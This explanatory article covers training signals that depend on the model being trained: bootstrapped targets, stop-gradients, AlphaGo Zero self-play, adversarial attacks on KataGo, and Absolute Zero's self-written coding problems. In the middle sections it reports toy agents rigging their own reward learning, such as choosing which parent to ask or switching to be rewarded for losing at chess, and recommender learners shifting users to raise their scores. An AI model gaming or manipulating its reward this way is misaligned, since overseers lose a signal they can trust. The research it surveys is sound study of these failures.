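# When a Model's Training Signal Is Independent of the Model Being Trained

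## What it means for a training signal to be independent of the model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model an input, checks the output against some standard, and changes the parameters slightly to improve the next output. In the textbook case, the standard comes from outside the model, such as a person's label for the animal in a photograph. In many systems now, models help produce the standard used to correct them. Go programs play against themselves, and language models grade their own answers or read web pages that earlier language models wrote. Whether such training can discover anything new or only reinforces what the model has already learned depends on how the correction is produced.

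Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$. A target $y$ is the output the model should have given. A loss is a number that measures how far the output fell from the target, for instance the squared difference $(f_\theta(x)-y)^2$. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up, and a gradient update takes a small step the other way:

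$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a toy model has one parameter and outputs its value. If the output is 3 and the target is 5, the loss is 4 and the gradient is $2(3-5)=-4$. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 3.4.

Often nobody can supply a target. For example, few people can name the best move in a chess position, even though they can see who won the game. The model is then trained on a reward, a number that scores what it did without stating what it should have done. This is called reinforcement learning. "Training signal" here means either a target or a reward. A signal is strictly independent of the model if, for a given input and output, it stays the same whatever the model's parameters are and whatever the model has done before. A reward that gives better moves higher scores can still be independent in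 this sense. It depends on the model if the same move in the same position would earn a different score because a different model played it.

### Where corrections come from

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that learning to predict and learning to act are corrected by different kinds of feedback. For a predictor, the observation alone shows which direction to update. If it gave rain a 30% chance and it rained, the probability should have been higher. An actor can't learn this from the outcome alone. A driver who takes the back roads and arrives late does not know which turn caused the delay, and can't tell how long the motorway would have taken because the feedback covers only the route driven.

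Demski concludes that an actor has to get its gradients from something that already has them. The standard example is actor-critic learning. One part of the system, the critic, learns to predict the total reward still to come. The other part, the actor, learns from those predictions. If the predicted total goes up after an action, training makes that action more likely. This works, but the actor's corrections come from another trained part of the same system, and they are only as good as the critic's predictions.

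Demski labels this part of the essay intuitive and conjectural, and he raises two difficulties himself. Policy-gradient methods credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on the errors to cancel over many trials. They need no critic, but their gradient is much noisier and, as far as he can tell, they need an environment that keeps returning to the same situations. Evolution also learns behaviour directly, with reproductive success as the score. So the claim that acting always requires a learned predictor looks too strong. It is harder to dispute the weaker claim that an observed outcome shows what the correct prediction was, while a reward does not show what the correct action was.

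Correcting a model's prediction against an observation assumes that the observation would have been the same whatever the model had predicted. A model can influence its own training signal in at least three ways.

### Three routes from the model to its signal

The model's behaviour can determine which inputs it trains on. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven Atari video games using the screen image and the score. If a network currently gives "move left" the highest value, most of its training examples come from the left-hand side of the screen. The examples shift to the right-hand side when "move right" gets the highest value.

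The model can help to compute the target. The Atari networks learned to estimate the value of each action, meaning the reward it would bring from then on, and the target for that estimate was

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $Q$ is the network's estimate of what each next action $a'$ is worth there, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only $r$ and $s'$ come from the game. Mnih and colleagues point out that these targets depend on the network's weights, whereas targets in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before learning begins.

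The model's outputs can also change the world that the training signal later comes from. For example, if a recommender system shows someone angry political videos for a month and the videos change that person, the clicks it trains on at the end of the month will reflect the change. Similarly, a published forecast can alter the event it predicts.

These routes affect independence to different degrees. When the Atari network drifts to the left of the screen, the game's scoring doesn't change, so the reward is still strictly independent by the definition above. But what the network learns can still depend on its own history. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may abandon the best action after one unlucky try and never collect the evidence that would correct its rating. In the recommender example, the signal itself has changed, because the same video would now draw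 a different click.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named part of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Read literally, this definition covers both the Atari network's drift and the changed viewer. They worried that a learning algorithm might learn to exploit the shift. In a toy model of content recommendation, they found that strong meta-learners (systems in which an outer learning process tunes an inner one) raised their performance by shifting the users. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari networks, also failed some of their simple tests for such behaviour.

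### What a stop-gradient hides

When a target contains the model's own estimate, the loss depends on the parameters through both the output and the target, so a program that differentiates it in full will adjust both. The usual way to prevent this is a stop-gradient. The software computes the target with the current model, then treats it as a constant when computing the update.

Mikulik and Hessel's *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, part of the documentation for a numerical computing library, gives a small example of temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimated value of one state using the estimated value of the next. Each state has three features, and its estimated value is the sum of those features weighted by the parameters (0.1, −0.1, 0). The first state has features (1, 2, −1), so its estimated value is −0.1. The next has features (2, 1, 0), so its estimated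 value is 0.1. The reward between them is 1 and there is no discount, so the target for the first state is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is 1.2 above its estimated value.

The full gradient of the squared error is (2.4, −2.4, 2.4). A step against it raises the first state's value and lowers the second's, so the loss shrinks partly because the target moves down toward the estimate. With the stop-gradient, the gradient is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4), and the step is computed only to raise the estimate toward 1.1. Mikulik and Hessel note that this second update is not the gradient of any loss function.

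With a step size of 0.05, the first state's value rises from −0.1 to 0.62. Because the two states share parameters, the second state's value also rises, from 0.1 to 0.58, which makes the next target 1.58. If the update is repeated on this one transition, the estimate and target converge at 3.5. With a constant target, the estimate would have stopped at 1.1. The stop-gradient makes each update treat the target as a constant, but the target still changes between updates because it depends on the parameters being trained.

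Training with a stop-gradient can still be sound. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) analysed a broad family of losses that compare a model with a target it generates, with no gradient passing through the target. They proved that the updates stop changing the model exactly when it equals that target. They also found that in MeanFlow, a method for training image generators that need only a few computing steps, the correct solution is the only point where the updates stop. Without the stop-gradient, the updates would move the model away from the correct solution. The drawback of using a stop-gradient is that the updates need not reduce any single loss function, and in bad cases they can cycle indefinitely.

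### Training as a repeated map

It helps to step back from single updates and treat a whole round of training as one operation. Call the current model $M_k$. A round turns it into the next model:

$$M_{k+1} = T(M_k)$$

The map $T$ includes the data, the rule for computing targets, the external rewards, the optimizer, and everything else about the round. A fixed point is a model $M^*$ with $T(M^*) = M^*$, so further training on its own targets leaves it unchanged. Shen and colleagues show that a full-sized step on a target held fixed by a stop-gradient is exactly one application of the map that produces the target.

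Three situations are worth separating. This grouping is meant for comparing cases and is not an established taxonomy, and a real system may fall under different headings for different questions it has to answer. An example with a single estimated number can illustrate all three. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and gives a reward $r$ on each visit, and let $v$ be the model's estimate of the state's value.

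With a strictly independent signal, someone has measured the state's long-run worth, found it to be 10, and written it down. A full round of training gives $T(v) = 10$ whatever $v$ was, and nothing of the starting model survives. (A large neural network may still end up in different places from different starts, but then the optimizer is responsible and not the signal.)

Suppose instead that nobody has measured anything, and the model uses $r + \gamma v$ as its target, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from 0, the estimates rise through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 toward 10. Starting from 50, they fall through 46 and 42.4 toward 10. The target moves every round, but outside information determines where it stops, because its fixed point is $r/(1-\gamma) = 10$, which doesn't depend on the starting estimate. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after fifty rounds about half a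 percent of the initial error is left. A map that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction, and on a complete space such as the number line it has exactly one fixed point. The Bellman operator, which applies the same kind of update to a whole table of states, is a contraction whenever the discount is below 1.

If $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the target for $v$ is $v$, so every number is a fixed point and the model keeps whatever value it started with. The two-state example from the JAX documentation has a milder form of the same defect. Its one reward makes the first state worth 1 more than the second but doesn't determine the level of either. Training settles at 3.5 and 2.5 when it starts from the parameters in the documentation, and at 3 and 2 when it starts from parameters of zero. Chance can also affect the result. If a model answers A half the time and B half the time, and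 is trained on ten of its own answers, of which seven happen to be A, it will then favour A, and nothing outside the model pushes it back towards an even split.

A map can also have no fixed point. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate grows by 1 each round forever.

The existence of a unique fixed point does not guarantee that training reaches it. The contraction argument applies to a table in which each state has its own entry. In a neural network, one update changes thousands of estimates at once, and Mnih and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning with nonlinear networks diverged. As precautions, they trained on random draws from a store of past experience, which averages over many earlier versions of the network's behaviour, and in each round they held the parameters inside the target at their previous values.

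Recent theoretical work has begun to identify when holding the target still is enough for training to converge. Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, studied training against a frozen copy of the model that is replaced periodically. The iterates converge to a neighbourhood of the fixed point if the update's sensitivity to the frozen copy is small enough compared with how strongly the update contracts on its own. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) considers a target that moves continuously with the model. It shows that training converges exponentially to a single fixed point under a condition that ensures the model approaches the current target faster than the target moves away. Both conditions limit how strongly the target may react to the model.

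### Unriggable and uninfluenceable rewards

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes independence for a related problem. In that problem, an agent starts without knowing its reward function and has to learn it while already pursuing it, for instance by asking people, so its actions can affect which reward function it learns.

They define two properties. A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's experience only serves as evidence about those facts. In symbols, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$, such that after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations

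$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but if the set of possible environments is rich enough, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions.

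The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so success earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. The analysis depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose the parents are certain to agree and equally likely to favour either career. Then the process is uninfluenceable, because the right career is already a fact about the world and asking either parent reveals it. The child picks its own input by choosing which parent to ask, but this does no harm.

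Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, though this world is still possible in both cases. If the process were uninfluenceable, banking and medicine would each have to be the one right career in this world, which is impossible.

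Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The process is now riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1, even though asking her is a pure loss by the standards of either career.

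Unriggability alone gives little protection. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour is still the rewarded one half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent flips the switch anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

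The paper also describes agents trained by Q-learning in a small grid world with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope, where each move lost the agent 0.1 in reward. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it went straight to the money and scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. A second agent used a counterfactual rule, which set the correct reward according to what the mother would have said had the agent followed a fixed route to her. It went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The rule makes any process uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does now can change what would have happened on the fixed route.

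An uninfluenceable reward roughly corresponds to a strictly independent signal. The agent in the paper knows how its reward function is determined and acts on that knowledge, whereas a network trained by gradient updates can drift toward an easy target without planning to. The formalism also doesn't cover targets computed by the model's own parameters. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that lets people revise the reward while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making a reward uninfluenceable requires settling a great deal in advance.

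### Independent is not the same as correct

A training signal can be independent of the model and still be wrong. If an annotator labelled every wolf in a photo collection as a dog, no model could influence those labels, and every model trained on them would learn the mistake. In the Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues deliberately simplified the score to limit the size of the updates, counting every gain during training as 1 and every loss as −1. The rule was the same for every network, but it treated large and small gains as equal, which the games do not, and they acknowledged that this could hurt performance.

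The same networks were trained on moving targets throughout, and they beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The looping state with a discount of 0.9 is a clearer example, because its estimate converges to the correct value of 10 from any starting point without anyone supplying that number. Training on moving targets can also converge reliably to a slightly wrong solution. The single fixed point in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* exists because of an added regularization term that stabilizes training, and the paper calculates how far this term moves the fixed point from the solution of the original problem.

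## AlphaGo Zero: self-play scored by the rules of Go

The board game Go provides a large-scale example of training with moving targets in which one part of the signal stays fixed. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Players remove the stones they surround, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

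### How the program learns

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position $s$ and the recent history of the game and outputs $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $p$ assigns a probability to each move. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program does not play straight from $p$. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. In training, one search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree of moves examined so far, always choosing the move $a$ with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

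$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and the constant $k$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with a probability of 0.5 that was chosen in 80 of them has a bonus of about $0.06k$. A move with a probability of 0.1 that was chosen in only 4 has a bonus of $0.2k$, so the search tries it next unless its average value is clearly worse. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages of all the moves that led there.

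After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities $\pi$, with $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. For the first 30 moves of a game, the temperature $\tau$ is 1, so a move with twice the visits is twice as likely to be played. After that, the program plays the most visited move.

These search probabilities are the target for $p$. The target for $v$ is the winner of the game. Once a game is over, every position in it receives $z = +1$ if the player to move there went on to win and $z = -1$ if that player lost. Training lowers the loss

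$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

If the network predicted $v = 0.2$ and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, and the third penalizes large parameters. In effect, the network learns to predict without searching what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating training games.

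The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also human games and hand-designed features. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone.

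AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, so its skill can't have been in the model already. It didn't come from human players either. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, though they are among the first things human beginners learn.

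### Which parts of the signal move

Both targets depend on the network being trained. This is clear for $\pi$, because the network guides the search that produces it. Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), which treats the program as a template for training aligned AI, describes $p$ as chasing a moving target.

The average target $z$, the winner, for a given position also changes as the players improve, even though the rules stay the same. In a much smaller game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With two stones left, the player to move should take both. If both players move at random, that player takes both stones half the time and wins. The other half of the time, that player takes one stone and the opponent takes the last. The average $z$ for this position is therefore 0. Once the players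 have learned to take both stones, it is 1. With three stones left, the player to move wins a quarter of random games but none against a competent opponent.

The rules for legal moves and for scoring a finished board stay fixed. Silver and colleagues say the only other things they supplied were the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference, nor does swapping the colours, apart from the points White gets for moving second. The score of a finished board is strictly independent of the model, but the score a mid-game move earns is not. The fixed rules are enough to get learning started because, as a commenter on Christiano's post observed, someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides move at random.

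The training signal depended on the model in one small way. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it estimated were clearly lost, so its estimates, rather than the rules, determined the winner of those games. Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of games to measure how often resigning was a mistake, and set the resignation threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%.

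### Correct values spread from the end of the game

The stone game is small enough to follow the whole process by hand. The learner keeps a table that marks each pile as won (W) or lost (L) for the player about to move. In every round it recomputes all the entries from the old table, marking a pile as won if some move leaves the opponent a pile marked lost, and as lost otherwise. Only one entry comes directly from the rules, and it never changes. The empty pile is lost for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. Suppose the learner starts with a poor table that marks every pile as lost.

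| Stones in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Round 1 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| Round 2 | W | W | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Round 3 | W | W | L | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| Round 4 | W | W | L | W | W | L | L | L | L |
| Round 5 | W | W | L | W | W | L | W | W | W |
| Round 6 | W | W | L | W | W | L | W | W | L |

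After the first round, the entries for piles of 1 and 2 are permanently correct, because a player can empty those piles at once. After the second round, the entry for 3 is too, since either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. The entries for larger piles flip between won and lost, regardless of the truth, until the correct entries extend up to them. After six rounds the table stops changing, with 3, 6 and 9 marked as lost, and a player wins by always leaving a multiple of three. Any other starting table would have led to the same final table.

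If the one fixed entry is reversed, so that the empty pile counts as won for the player to move, the same procedure from the same starting table settles after five rounds, with piles of 1, 4 and 7 lost. This is the correct solution to the opposite game, in which whoever takes the last stone loses. Nothing inside the training process would show that someone had entered the wrong rule, because the second table is as consistent as the first. If no rule scored the empty pile and the learner kept its own guess for it, that guess would determine which of the two games it learned.

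### Why the rules of Go fix a single value

The same argument covers any game that is finite, has two players with exactly opposed interests (a zero-sum game), leaves nothing to chance and hides nothing from either player (perfect information). The rules give every finished game a number for one player and its negative for the other. Take a position in which every legal move ends the game. The player to move picks the best of several fixed numbers, so the position has a fixed value as well. Positions one step further back get their values in the same way:

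$$V(s) = \max_a\,\bigl[-V(s_a)\bigr]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign appears because it is then the opponent's turn. Since the game can't go on forever, the calculation eventually reaches the opening position. AlphaGo Zero's training games lasted at most 722 moves.

There can be only one value. If both players could guarantee a win, a game in which each used their winning method would have two winners, which is impossible. Many ways to play may be equally good, but they all lead to the same result. With three stones, for example, both moves lose.

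Training may still miss this value, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and a network has to generalize from the tiny fraction it is trained on. Even good programs can be further from perfect play than people suppose. In the board game Awari, a database gives the correct result for every position. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts that when Romein and Bal checked two top Awari programs that people had assumed were almost perfect, one chose a correct move 82% of the time and the other 87%.

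### Games whose rules leave several outcomes open

Fixed rules do not always lead to a single result. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each must choose a side. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. In game theory, each safe arrangement is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing alone. Two copies of a program could learn either equilibrium, and a program that learned to keep left would crash into a driver who keeps right.

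With three players this can happen even if the payoffs always add up to zero. In one such game, each player names one of the others. If two players name each other, each gains 1 and the third loses 2. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. Any of the three pairs can form, and once one has, neither member gains by switching and the third player can't break it up alone. The rules specify every payoff, but which player loses 2 depends on the history of play.

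Experiments with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, gave evidence of this. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained an agent from scratch by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game without messages, the researchers found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained first on human games. The company's later Diplomacy agent, Cicero (2022), kept self-play close to a model of human play.

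Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested self-play in a negotiation game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and both get nothing if their final claims are incompatible. A player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$, where $X$ is their own item score and $Y$ is the other player's. The game is cooperative when $\lambda = 1$ and zero-sum when $\lambda = -1$. When $\lambda = 0$, each player's reward is their own score. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores.

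Over up to ten rounds, the average score between copies rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the game where each player kept their own score. The gains carried over to games with people, where scores rose from 4.6 to 11.6 and from 0.8 to 4.9. So self-play can help without a theoretical guarantee. But most of the gain seems to have come from learning to finish a game, since before self-play the model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. GPT-3.5 also had a head start over AlphaGo Zero, because it had learned human conventions from text before any self-play.

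Some of the skill worked only when the model played with a copy of itself. After training, 89.6% of cooperative games between copies ended in a division that neither side could improve on without leaving the other worse off, compared with 38.0% of games with a human partner. Human mistakes account for part of this gap, but a private convention between copies would produce the same pattern.

In the zero-sum version, where theory is most encouraging, the model did not improve against GPT-4 and often failed to reach agreements with people. The rules may explain part of this. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because the other side either gets nothing or refuses to agree. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is zero and refusing to agree is already optimal. That left little for the model to learn from self-play except how to exploit a weaker opponent.

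### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

The rules of Go determine the correct value of every position, but a program that picks its own training examples, as the Atari networks did, can still keep a mistake. In the stone game, suppose the learner corrects only the piles that come up in its games, and its table wrongly marks a pile of 3 as won. A pile of 4 then looks lost, because both moves seem to leave the opponent a winning pile. If the learner always takes two stones when every move looks lost, it leaves 2 and the opponent takes both. The learner loses every game from 4, as its table predicts, and never reaches 3 from there, so the error survives although the scoring is perfect. When the learner faces 5 stones, it leaves 4, and an opponent who knows the game can take one and win.

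DeepMind added random noise to the search so that AlphaGo Zero might try any move. This would soon expose the mistake in the stone game, but Go has so many possible positions that no amount of noise would let the program reach more than a tiny fraction of them.

KataGo, a free Go program, trains in the same style as AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind extended to chess and shogi. It is very strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, after studying the program for months. He said afterwards that even with that handicap he could not be confident of beating it consistently. The KataGo project has collected about 95 million training games in its current public run. The project warns on its website that the program's ratings may be slightly inflated because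 its networks play only one another.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for the blind spots by training a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by luring it into passing too early under the scoring rules it had trained on. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

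They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

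The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so these results show how far real training fell short.

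KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. The existing adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of the special positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.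 The table below shows results for ring attacks. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
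| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program ran 512 simulations per move but only 4% when it ran 4,096. But a different adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, then using the rule against repeating a position to block the recapture.

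The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits has little incentive to explore. KataGo's success against fixed attacks supports this, since it learned to handle the missing positions once they were in its training games. But the networks also generalize poorly from the examples they get. Networks that had trained on many rings still failed on rings with a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle, so missing positions can't be the whole explanation.

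Fixing the weakness with more examples takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, or training the model against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself.

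## Absolute Zero: problems written by the model and checked by running code

A language model learning to reason usually practises on problems that people have collected together with their answers. Training on such a collection with a reward for each correct final answer is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without the collection. The model writes its own coding problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, supplies the answers.

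The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

### One model in two roles

Every problem consists of a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output. The same model then acts as solver, with part of the problem hidden.

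| Task | The solver sees | The solver must give | The interpreter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | the output | whether it equals the real output |
| Abduction | program and output | an input | whether the program turns it into that output |
| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | a program | whether it also gets the hidden examples right |

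For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes ten new inputs and a message to help the solver. The solver sees half of the examples.

A new problem enters the pool if its program runs without an error, uses no banned modules and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the pool with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. When the proposer writes a deduction or abduction problem, its prompt contains six earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

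The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on how often the current solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the fraction of eight attempts that were correct, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.75, and one solved in six attempts earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues say moderately difficult problems earn the most, but under this formula the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a problem the solver gets right only once.

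### One program through the loop

One of the programs in the paper replaces each number in a list with another and adds up the results. In shortened form:

```python
def f(numbers):
    swap = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(swap[n] for n in numbers)
```

Suppose the input is [1, 2, 3]. The interpreter computes 3 + 1 + 0 and records 4. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list and has to answer 4. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 4 and has to find a list that produces it. [1, 2, 3], [4] and [0, 0] are all correct, and the interpreter accepts any of them.

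In the induction task, the solver no longer sees the program. The five visible examples are:

| Input | Output |
|---|---:|
| [0] | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 4 |
| [4, 1] | 7 |
| [2, 1, 0] | 6 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] | 7 |

The proposer's message reveals only that the function turns a list of integers into one integer. If the solver guesses that the function replaces each number and then adds the results, the five visible examples give five equations for the five unknown replacements, and their only solution is the original table. The solver's program then also returns 9 for the hidden list [1, 1, 1], where a program that only stored the five visible answers would fail.

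If two of the eight attempts succeed, the solver's update makes those two answers more likely, and the proposer's update makes problems like this one more likely. Both updates change the same network. Once the solver gets the problem right every time, the proposer gets no reward for it.

### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which they had used in training. The table below compares models built on Qwen2.5-7B, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models from Alibaba. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

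| Model | Starting point | Human-curated training examples | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
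| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | | | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

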